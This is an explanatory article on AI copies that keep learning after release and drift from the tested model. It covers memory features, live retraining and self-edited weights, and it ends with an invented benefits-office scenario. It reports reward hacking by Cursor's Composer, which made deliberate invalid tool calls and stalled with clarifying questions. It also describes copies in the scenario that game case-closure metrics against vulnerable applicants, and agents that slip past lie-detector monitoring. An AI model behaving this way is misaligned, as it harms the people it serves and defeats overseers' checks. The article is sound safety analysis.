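# Catastrophe scenarios from deployed AI copies that keep learning and diverge from the original model

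## What does it mean for deployed copies of an AI to keep learning?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on vast amounts of text. A company trains one model, tests it and then runs many copies of it for different customers. For years, those copies stayed the same however long people used them. Developers are now building assistants that learn on the job. Some researchers worry that copies that passed their tests at release could change over months of use, some of them for the worse, and that the harm might be discovered only once it was widespread and hard to undo. How serious this risk is depends largely on what "learning on the job" means, since the phrase covers several different arrangements.

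A law firm and a hospital might each use a copy of the same assistant. On the first day, an employee at each place types, "A relative wants a copy of this file. Can I send it?" Both copies reply that it depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. Six months later, the two copies answer differently, even though the company that makes the assistant hasn't released a new version. The law firm's copy advises against sending anything, drafts a polite refusal and points to the partner in charge of the case, because lawyers there corrected it whenever it did otherwise. The hospital's copy asks whether the patient has signed the release form and, if so, gets the file ready.

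A copy is one running instance of the model plus whatever it has learned since release. A fleet is all the copies in use at a given time.

### The frozen model

A language model uses its weights, the numbers set by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts ordinary text well, then so that it behaves as its developer wants, for example by refusing dangerous requests. The developer then stops adjusting the weights, tests the model and releases it. Every deployed copy starts as this released model, which is the version the test results describe.

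The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It argues that current safety methods rely completely on the freeze, because freezing guarantees that users get the same model that the testers examined. A frozen model carries nothing over from one use to the next. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for programmers who build on its Claude models, promises that each model name refers to one fixed snapshot and that an updated version comes out under a new name. The systems around the weights, such as safety filters and the software that routes requests, can still change and slightly alter the model's behaviour.

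If the law firm and the hospital both used frozen copies, a given question would produce the same distribution of answers in both places, now and in six months, though not always the same answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked one fixed model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, with the randomness turned off so that the software always chose the most probable token. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because the servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the batch size affects the rounding in the arithmetic. Once the researchers removed that effect, all 1,000 replies matched.

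So one odd reply from the hospital's copy is no sign that it has learned anything. To find out, someone would have to ask that copy and the released model the same question many times and compare how often each kind of answer came up.

### Where the learning goes

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by the part that changes with experience. Next to the frozen system they put three levels of learning, which the law firm's assistant can illustrate:

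| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | At the law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Every request meets the released model afresh |
| In-context | The running text of the conversation | Until the session ends | A partner's correction holds for the rest of that conversation |
| Storage-based | An outside store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | The copy saves a note, "refer requests for client files to the partner", and finds it next month |
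| Parameter-based | The weights, or how the system's parts connect | Across sessions | The correction becomes training data, and the copy refuses without any note telling it to |

One system can learn at several levels at once. Learning within a session is lost when the session ends, so it cannot by itself make a copy diverge over six months. Continual learning usually means a lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from its own experience after release, without a new version. Most storage-based learning today is text-based, which means the system keeps what it learns in readable notes, instructions, skills or tools while its weights stay fixed. Chatbots with a memory feature already work this way. Weight-based learning changes the weights.

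The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article uses the term more narrowly, for changes to the weights only, and explicitly excludes memory and document lookup. Its example is a coding assistant whose weights shift whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that the model in month six differs from the one in month one. The article defines the term this way because someone can delete a stored document that causes trouble, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a large difference in how hard a change is to undo, but a law firm's copy that reads its own note before every answer still behaves differently from the released model, and a test of the released model would miss it.

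Pacchiardi and colleagues cover both cases with a single piece of notation. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the internal state of a system after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state includes everything that can influence the next answer: earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, the weights. When an input $x$ arrives, the system draws its output $y$ from a probability distribution

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x),$$

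and the environment returns some feedback $r$, which might be a correction, a thank-you or an error message. An update rule, which can go by the letter $U$, then produces the next state:

$$z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t},\, x,\, y,\, r).$$

A frozen system's state never changes, so $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ and the distribution depends only on the input. The two copies in the example began at the same $z_{0,0}$, have the same rule $U$ and now receive the same $x$. They answer differently because different past inputs and feedback have led them to different states, without anyone tampering with either copy.

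A copy's outputs also affect what people ask it next, which creates a feedback loop. If the hospital's copy handles release forms well, staff will bring it more of them, and it will learn still more about them. Some systems also choose part of their next input themselves, for instance by deciding which tool to run. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such loops to make it harder to predict how a copy will change than if it learned from a fixed stream of tasks.

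A system's full state is far too big to inspect directly, so a behavioural profile describes the system with a much shorter list of what it can do (capabilities) and what it tends to do (propensities, such as how often it refuses or how honest it is). The profile leaves out particular facts, which is useful because learning a fact needn't change how a system behaves more generally. For example, a law firm's copy that has memorised a client's billing record has a new state, but it may be just as careful and skilled as before.

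### Three ways to run a fleet

The copies described so far each learn alone. With thousands or millions of copies, the developer also has to decide whether they learn from one another. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) asks how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be, and offers two scenarios. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute. In the other, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

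In both of these fleets, each copy learns alone, so it diverges from the other copies as well as from the released model. The companies' 500 models would each change differently. An inspector who examined the law firm's copy would learn little about the hospital's, and an average over the fleet could look fine even if a few copies had gone badly wrong.

Copies can instead share a memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system in which each user's copy turns its experience into general procedures and adds them to a common pool. Before a task, a copy can retrieve up to five procedures from its own collection or the pool. Users' preferences stay private. In the running example, the law firm's copy could share "check that the person asking has authority" with the hospital's copy, but should not share "refer it to the partner". In *SkillClaw*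 (2026), a central engine collects records of work from many users' agents, updates a library of skills and sends the library back to all of them.

In a fleet with a shared memory, the copies drift partly together because each keeps its own notes but all draw on the same pool. Comparing copies would therefore not reveal a bad lesson that all of them had picked up. The pool also allows spread between copies, the passing of a learned behaviour or aim from one copy to others, but it gives an inspector one place to look.

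In the remaining design, one central model learns from every deployment and is then sent back out to all of them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who leads the AI company SSI, described the starting point as something like a very bright 15-year-old who is sent out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, then described copies learning different jobs all over the economy and "amalgamating their learnings" in a single model. After each merger, the law firm and the hospital would again have identical copies, but those copies may differ greatly from the model that the developer tested. A single test could in principle cover every copy if it finished before the next merger.

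Both storage-based and weight-based learning can happen separately in each copy or centrally for all copies. Products may well combine these designs, with a central model for general skills and private notes for each customer.

### Drift, misalignment and new versions

Drift is a gradual move of a copy's behaviour away from that of the released model. The word says nothing about whether the move is good. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, proposes to measure something close to it as a distance between an agent's state at two times:

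$$D(t_0,t_1)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}\alpha_\ell\, d_\ell\!\left(z^{(\ell)}_{t_0},\,z^{(\ell)}_{t_1}\right).$$

The five layers $\ell$ are the original training, the later training in good behaviour, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights after release. For each layer, $d_\ell$ measures how far it has moved and $\alpha_\ell$ measures how much it matters for safety. The formula makes the idea precise but leaves open the hard part of choosing the distances and the $\alpha$s. Tallam also defines observable drift, which is what an overseer can see, and sees the problem arising when actual drift grows much faster than observable drift.

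A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or follows rules, that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without drift. If training left the released model with a bad aim, every copy has that aim from the first day, even if the copies never learn anything more. Much drift also involves no misalignment. The law firm's copy, for example, became stricter because the lawyers wanted it to. But suppose the hospital's copy learned that busy nurses complain less when it skips the question about the release form, and so stopped asking it. That would be drift into misalignment, because neither the hospital nor the developer intended the copy to put avoiding complaints ahead of the patient's consent.

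Ordinary version updates also differ from drift. An update can change a model's behaviour much more in a day than drift does in a year, but a developer decides to make it, can test the result before anyone uses it, and gives it a new name. Drift is gradual and has no clear point at which to do these things. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article asks whether a model is a new version after a million conversations, or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

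The line between continual learning and version updates blurs for the central design. The difference is whether the company tests the model and decides to release it before anyone uses what it has learned. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers a company that keeps its fast-learning system in-house and releases snapshots of it about as often as it can test them thoroughly. If those snapshots stay frozen in use, customers are getting more frequent version updates. If the merged model goes straight to the hospital untested, it is continual learning in the full sense, even if the company gives it a new version number.

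### How far an update can go, and who can read it

In all three fleets, it also matters whether updates are bounded and how readable they are. A bounded update cannot take a copy beyond a set distance from the released model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* defines unbounded updates as ones that let a copy drift arbitrarily far from the version that was tested. According to the essay, both properties are matters of degree, and every risk it discusses is much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable.

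How readable a copy's learning is doesn't determine how tightly it is bounded, whether the learning is stored as text or in the weights. A page of notes with a fixed maximum length is readable and fairly tightly bounded. A library of skills and home-made tools that grows for years is readable, at least line by line, but may have no real bound. Weight changes are hard to read even when they are small, but a developer could limit their size or reset them every night. Any such limit also needs a way to measure change. A cap on how much the weights may move, for example, limits behaviour only if small weight changes produce small changes in behaviour, which is not a safe assumption.

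Learning is easier to trace when a copy stores it as text notes than when it changes the copy's weights. If the weights stay fixed, the released model would behave the same way as the copy when given the same notes and tools, so a tester can remove the notes one at a time to see which of them makes the difference. Changes to the weights can't be separated like this. A developer who has kept an old set of weights can restore it, which is one form of rollback (returning a copy to an earlier state), but the copy then loses everything useful it has learned since.

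A person can read an agent's stored memories and still not know how they affect its behaviour. Tallam ran a small experiment on an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, whose written self-description called for careful, cautious answers. Tallam changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated how decisive the agent was on five risky workplace tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and the memories, then fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so about 68% of the shift remained.

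The result shows that a partial rollback can mislead, since anyone who checked only the self-description would have found it back to normal. It does not suggest that a complete rollback would fail, because it comes from one model and five tasks, and the memories stayed by design.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* concedes that text files are easier to copy than weights, so a persona or an aim stored in files can spread more easily. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release copies with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, but this could change if such copies turned out to be much better at their jobs and open-source developers released them first.

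### Drift for the better

Customers want much of this drift, because a frozen assistant keeps making mistakes that users have already corrected. A law firm, for example, would not want the vendor to reset its copy every morning.

Hu and colleagues also found gains when they tested how often AI agents got a step right in tasks on real websites. Qwen 3.6-27B got 36.9% of steps right without any memory, 43.1% when a copy could use its own user's past experience, and 47.2% when it could also use other people's. The three other models they tested also did better with each addition. The researchers prepared these memories in advance and kept them fixed during the test, so the figures measure the value of stored experience, not the effect of months of unsupervised learning. Sharing more did not always help. In a coding test scored out of 100, copies of Gemma 4-26B got 57.6 when they shared only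 procedures, but 50.1 when they could also see other users' preferences.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of experience more directly. It gives a system a series of related problems, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, then subtracts the score the same system gets when it tackles each problem without experience of the others. This gain is expressed as a share of the improvement still available. All twelve combinations of model and memory method had a positive average gain across six fields of work, ranging from 6.2% to 25.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most when it simply reread its full history, and the purpose-built memory systems did worse.

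Those averages include many cases in which experience made performance worse. Halfway through the database questions, the researchers changed the database's layout, and systems often kept relying on what they had learned before, even with feedback that their answers were wrong. Others drew general rules from coincidences. The series were also short, tens of problems rather than months of work, and none of the systems changed its weights.

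Both sets of tests measure only success at the task, which is one part of a behavioural profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patient privacy. A hospital copy that found files faster but stopped asking about the release form would score higher on tests like these.

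## Which AI systems already learn after release?

Many people already use assistants, such as ChatGPT, that learn after release by keeping notes about their users. Learning that changes the model's weights is rarer. The company that makes the code editor Cursor retrains its model on what users do and can release a new version every five hours, though it tests each version first. Models that rewrite their own weights are still at the research stage.

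### Notes, instruction files and "dreaming"

ChatGPT first got a memory in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the assistant wrote notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes also went stale, so a user could still get tips for dinner in Singapore long after returning home. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which selects what to keep from past chats without being asked. A more capable version began to reach paying users in the US on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works*. It revises its notes as time passes, for example to record that a planned trip has taken place. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the feature too.

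Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them. The summary covers only the highlights, and OpenAI suggests asking the model for more detail. The memory may consist of readable text, but users mostly see the model's description of it.

Anthropic uses the same word for a feature for developers who build agents, which are programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. It announced the feature on 6 May 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. Agents save notes as they work, and over many sessions these notes fill up with duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's technical guide, *Dreams*, explains that in a dream, a model uses the existing notes and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions to write a new set of notes. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns it found in the transcripts.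 This takes between a few minutes and a few hours.

A dream never alters the original notes, so a developer who reviews the result and dislikes it can easily discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can either review the changes or let dreaming update the memory automatically. It also advertises that dreaming can pick up habits that many agents share, such as recurring mistakes or a team's preferences. Lessons can therefore already pass from one copy to others within a single organisation. The feature was still a research preview in November 2026.

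Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, told Anthropic that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests with dreaming. The agents remembered, for example, how to get around problems with particular file types. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the rate before dreaming must have been about 17% or less. Gains may be smaller where agents already succeed more often. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes a customer who says memory made its document checks 30% faster.

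Coding agents can also learn by editing the instruction files that tell them how to work on a project. In Anthropic's Claude Code, several agents working on one task can share one such file, CLAUDE.md, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats this as an early case of shared memory. Skill libraries like the one in SkillClaw extend this sharing to many users.

### Cursor retrains its model on live use

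Cursor's coding model, Composer, keeps learning after release through updates to its weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where a program can check whether the code works. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is not. Cursor therefore trains Composer on the reactions of real users, as it had already done with an earlier model, Tab.

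Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor's software converts the users' reactions into rewards, which are scores for how well the model did. Reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, then adjusts all the model's weights. Before releasing the result, Cursor runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the model hasn't become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the training data come from the same version that is being trained. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

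Cursor measured the gains in an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old one. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but they can add up when a company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for learning without doing what the measure was meant to track. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples never received a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

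The second form looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Asking is often right, but the reward never shifted to favour making the edits, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

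Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. The argument is fair for coding, where the person who gives the feedback usually also suffers from bad work. It applies less well to the hospital from the earlier example, where busy nurses might be happy with a copy that stopped asking about the patient's consent. Even at Cursor, it took a statistic about all users to reveal the problem with the clarifying questions, because any single question would have looked reasonable.

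The checks before release can also miss small losses that add up, if they compare each version only with the one before. Suppose that some quality the rewards don't measure, such as care with private data, fell by 0.01% with each version. No test would detect such a small drop, but after a year of five-hour cycles the total loss would be about 16%. Nothing suggests that this has happened to Composer, and a company can avoid it by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

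All Composer users use the same central model, so Cursor's system is more like very frequent version updates than a set of copies that diverge from one another. However, Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

### Retraining as a service

Other companies, such as Datawizz (2026), now sell products that do something similar by turning everyday use into training data. In customer support, Datawizz's product treats an employee's correction to a suggested reply as a sign of what the company prefers, and a reopened complaint as a failure. It tests each update on recent real requests before the update goes live. Shopify retrained an agent in its shopping software this way, and ZenML, which collects such case studies, reports that the agent produced better results than the leading general models at 96% lower cost. Gains like these give companies a strong commercial reason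 to retrain, even if they have no interest in assistants that learn like people.

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft added two kinds of learning to Foundry, its platform for building AI agents. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that experts can rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and that their comments feed into its next round of improvement. Customers can also train some models by reinforcement learning on their own organisation's data. Foundry measures quality, safety, speed and cost, and each improvement becomes the baseline for the next.

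### Why learning in the weights is hard

Researchers have tried for decades to build networks that learn continually, and the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores different pieces of knowledge in many of the same weights, so changing those weights to learn something new can damage what it learned before. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, some evidence suggests that larger language models may forget even more.

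A common workaround is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights. The extra weights for one adaptation take up about as much storage as a short phone video, and a developer can remove them to get the original model back. LoRA works for modest adjustments, such as matching a company's house style, but works poorly for large changes in skill.

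A model may retain a fact from new training and still be unable to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that updated the weights of Qwen3 models to teach them invented facts, then taught them 20 to 100 more. When the training data only repeated the bare statement of a fact, the models could recite it but often couldn't apply it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting and applying from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. A hospital's copy trained on one sentence about a new consent rule might therefore quote the rule correctly but fail to follow it.

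### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model prepares its own training material. When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", which may restate the information in several forms and choose training settings. A standard training program then trains the model on the self-edit, which permanently changes its weights. An outer process uses reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing self-edits, rewarding those that improve the updated model's performance.

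Google's researchers have tackled forgetting through the structure of the model. In *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and Mirrokni start from the two kinds of memory in a standard language model: the current text, which changes with every token, and the weights, which stay frozen after release. Their design fills in the range between these extremes with blocks of weights that update at different speeds. In simplified form, the weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$ of block $\ell$ change at step $i$ by the rule

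$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1}=\theta^{(\ell)}_i-\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}}^{i}\eta_t\, f(\theta^{(\ell)}_t;x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C^{(\ell)},\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the correction computed from the input $x_t$, and $\eta_t$ sets how strongly to apply it. The block collects corrections for $C^{(\ell)}$ steps and then applies them all at once. Blocks with a larger $C$ change less often, so they adapt more slowly but retain older knowledge better. Behrouz and Mirrokni's prototype, Hope, beat standard models on tests of language and common sense and was good at finding details in long texts. But it is a proof of concept, and IBM's Gabe Goodhart judged in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results do not solve forgetting.

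In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add a sleep phase, in which the model takes in little or no new information and reworks what it has already learned. First, the model switches on some unused weights in its slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned, which frees the faster blocks for new material. Then it "dreams", generating its own practice data and training on them by reinforcement learning, without human supervision. They report that the sleep phase helped in tests of learning new facts, learning from a few examples and working with long texts.

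The "dreaming" that OpenAI and Anthropic sell rewrites notes. Google's method of the same name rewrites the model's weights, which leaves no document for a person to review. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues also reject any division between training and use, so their plan never freezes the weights.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues removed the training program as well. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download, its own graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and change its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal activity. The software blocked the calculations that ordinary training relies on, so every change had to come from the model's own reasoning.

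In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers hit the length limit before they were finished, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. It therefore looked for whatever kept it from stopping. It compared its internal activity in finished and unfinished answers and found a direction $u$ along which they differed. Its first edits, in late layers of the network, made things worse, and it dropped them. Then it moved to an early layer and changed two weight matrices $W$ there by

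$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W.$$

The edit weakens $uu^{\top}W$, the part of the matrix that writes along $u$, by 5%. On 490 new problems, with a much higher length limit, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Eight later sessions added a safeguard in which the software tested each proposed edit on problems the model couldn't otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit. It submitted in three sessions and withdrew in five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points and the second best by 4.0. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting throughout the network, after which fewer answers hit the length limit. Before the edit, one answer had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. The improvement seems to have come from less repetition rather than better mathematics.

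The model could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. When Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of the copy's weights with noise, it solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, working only from the damaged weights, found the faulty matrix and restored the copy enough to solve 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original.

Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, the 4-billion one broke itself and then withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with size. Four models from one family are weak evidence for a general trend, but the result suggests that more capable models will be better at this.

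The experiment is still some way from an assistant that changes itself over months of work. Each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and the improvements were all in mathematics. The edits are short programs, so a person can undo them and read exactly what changed in the weights. But a reader can learn almost nothing from "add 0.5 to this setting in every layer" about how the model will now treat a patient's file. Fan and colleagues recommend that people test each new version for safety as well as skill, and approve it before use.

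### Why companies want learning on the job

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for AI and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever later agreed that it was a major obstacle, according to Transformer. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

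Patel set out the case more fully in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). AI companies train models on huge numbers of tasks that a computer can check and replay. That suits coding, where a thousand copies can attempt the same problem from the same starting point. Nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a business a thousand times, so a model has to learn such work from a small amount of real experience. A released model gets plenty of that experience, including evidence of what customers want and where it makes mistakes. Most of this never improves the model, even though Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve customers.

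A model might be able to learn a job from this experience without any change to its weights. Patel considers giving the model a context window (the text it can work with at one time) long enough for six months of work, which is about how long new employees often need to become useful. Patel doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because the stored text and the computing power needed to process it keep growing. Storing lessons in the weights also forces the model to compress them, which can help it see general patterns.

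The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagrees and expects that simply scaling up today's systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. So far, products have mostly used the easier method of sorting and shortening their notes, as dreaming does, which meets part of Patel's objection without changing the weights. The short tests described earlier, in which simple rereading did best, also favor this method.

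### Will copies with separately learning weights reach the public?

LoRA makes the differences between copies small enough to store cheaply, so storage is unlikely to stop a company from giving every user a copy with its own weights. It is less clear whether companies will want to let those differences grow without checking each change.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives one reason to think vendors won't release models whose weights keep changing. Following HunterJay's post *Prosaic Continual Learning*, it argues that bounded, readable learning may be good enough to automate most office work. If a law firm's assistant can do its job with a well-kept set of notes, the vendor has little reason to risk weight changes that no one sees. Customers may not want those changes either. Goodhart points out that businesses trust a model partly because it works the same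 from day to day.

Competition could change this. A developer can refuse to release such copies, but it can't stop others from building them from models that anyone can download. Fan and colleagues' best results came from an open model, and each of those sessions took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Companies with closed models may follow if such copies do much better work, but nobody has shown that the copies would. Existing experiments compare a self-edited model with the same model before editing, not with an unedited model given good notes.

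Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in the essay, argues that notes are not enough for the most ambitious kind of learning. Humanity has done this kind of learning since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then building further fields on them without outside help. A language model copes badly with a large body of connected ideas if its training included nothing like it. Holding centuries of such ideas in the context window would therefore fail, and the weights would have to change. Byrnes doubts that language models could learn this way even then.

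The argument is plausible for learning on that scale, but it applies more to research, such as the search for cancer treatments, than to a law firm's assistant, which doesn't need to found new sciences. According to the essay, companies would keep learners of this kind mostly in-house and share them only with trusted partners, unless competitors or regulators pushed them to do otherwise. In that case, the copies most likely to drift far would be few but among the most capable, and outsiders would see little of them.

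A compromise is emerging for ordinary customers, in which each organisation gets its own weights but updated models must still pass a test before use. Microsoft lets customers train models on their own data, and Cursor is considering versions for individual organisations. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, goes furthest, describing a service in which newly trained versions arrive every hour and a single product may run a different model for each customer. If 500 companies each had a model that changed hourly, 12,000 versions a day would need testing. People could not review that many, so the tests would have to be automatic, and any change they didn't measure would go straight into use.

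## What happens in the scenario, step by step?

A change that no test measures can slip into one customer's copy and do very little harm. For such changes to end in a catastrophe, six things would have to be true:

1. Many copies of the same released model are at work.
2. Each copy keeps learning from its own experience.
3. That experience pushes some copies towards harmful behaviour.
4. Nobody checks the copies individually.
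5. The harm is slow or scattered, or looks like success.
6. By the time people recognise the harm, undoing it costs more than those in charge are willing to pay.

### A benefits office

Suppose a government gives the same AI assistant to 300 local benefits offices. This example and its figures are invented. Each office gets its own copy, which reads applications for help with rent, asks for missing documents and recommends a decision to a caseworker. Each copy handles 500 cases a month, so together they handle 150,000.

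A bad habit does more harm when more copies share it. If one copy wrongly turned away 20 families a month, it would harm 240 in a year, and the matter would probably end with a public apology. Sixty copies with the same habit would harm 14,400. If there were only a handful of copies, one of them would have to hold an unusually powerful position, such as running an AI company's research, to cause a catastrophe.

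Every Friday, each copy also receives its office's figures for the week, compares them with what it did, and adds a lesson or two to its notes. Within a few months, the 300 copies no longer all treat applicants the same way.

Frozen copies could also do harm, because the testers might have missed a fault or the law might change while the assistant stayed the same. But every copy would have the same fault, so anyone could find it by examining one of them.

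What a copy learns depends on what its office rewards. In October, one copy happens to ask a group of applicants for an extra bank statement, and a third of them never reply. Under the rules, the office closes a case after 30 days without an answer. The office has its best month on record, and the copy writes in its notes, "Ask for further proof of income early." Over the winter, it finds that people who have moved often, or who applied by phone because they read poorly, are the least likely to answer, and it asks them for the most documents. Its notes don't mention turning people away. By spring, 60 copies have learned some version of this trick, a form of reward hacking.

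The other 240 copies learn useful things, such as how to get income figures directly from the tax office. If all 300 had learned only useful things, they would still have diverged from the released model, but the government would just have 300 assistants that had each learned about their own town. Bad lessons are most likely where the job rewards them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time.

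The ministry does check the assistant's work. Each month, an auditor reads 200 cases picked at random from the whole country. Before the copies changed, about 5% of decisions were wrong, so the auditor usually found about 10. In the 60 offices, the rate is now 9%, but they are only a fifth of all offices, so the national rate has risen by just

$$\frac{60}{300}\times 4 = 0.8 \text{ percentage points.}$$

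The auditor now finds 11 or 12 wrong decisions. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three, so nobody investigates. A sample of 200 cases from one of the 60 offices would contain about 18 wrong decisions, enough to raise questions. But sampling every office this way would mean reading 60,000 cases a month, 40% of the total, and the ministry bought the assistant to save labour.

If someone did check every copy, and the checks measured the right thing, the ministry could reset the bad ones within weeks and the harm would stay small. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine a developer that monitors its agents with lie detectors and retrains them whenever the detectors fire. Agents that the detectors miss never get corrected, so they make up a growing share of the population. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal think this account is probably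 wrong for current agents, but are less sure about more powerful ones.

Meanwhile, every number the minister sees improves. The average wait falls by a third and the backlog disappears. Complaints fall too, because people who give up on an application rarely complain about it. The harm reaches an extra 1,200 families a month, spread over 60 towns. Some fall behind on rent and lose their homes a year later, when nobody connects the loss to a letter the family didn't answer.

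Human institutions can fool themselves in the same way. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' pay and promotion. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%.

If the 60 copies had started rejecting every applicant one Monday, applicants would have called to complain all day and the offices would have switched the copies off by Tuesday. People usually respond quickly to obvious harm, and that protects them unless the damage comes faster than they can act.

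Eighteen months later, a housing charity compares eviction records with closed applications and publishes the results. By then, about 21,600 families have wrongly lost help. The ministry can repair the copies in an afternoon by deleting their notes. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* notes that a developer can almost always return an AI to its initial state. But the ministry has let go two-thirds of its caseworkers and closed the course that trained new ones. A reset would bring back the queues just before an election, and somebody would have to reopen thousands of cases. So the minister orders a review and forbids the assistant to ask for extra bank statements, and the copies learn to ask for a letter from the landlord instead.

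The government could afford a proper repair, but the people who decide are not the ones who lose their homes. If the repair had been cheap, or a court had forced the minister to pay for it, the families would have got their money, though late, and the harm would have stopped.

At this point the scenario is a scandal rather than a catastrophe, because the courts, the press and the rest of the government can still correct one ministry's failure. A catastrophe would require similar failures in many institutions at about the same time, leaving few healthy ones to repair the others. Researchers discuss this possibility under the names "gradual disempowerment" and "accumulative risk".

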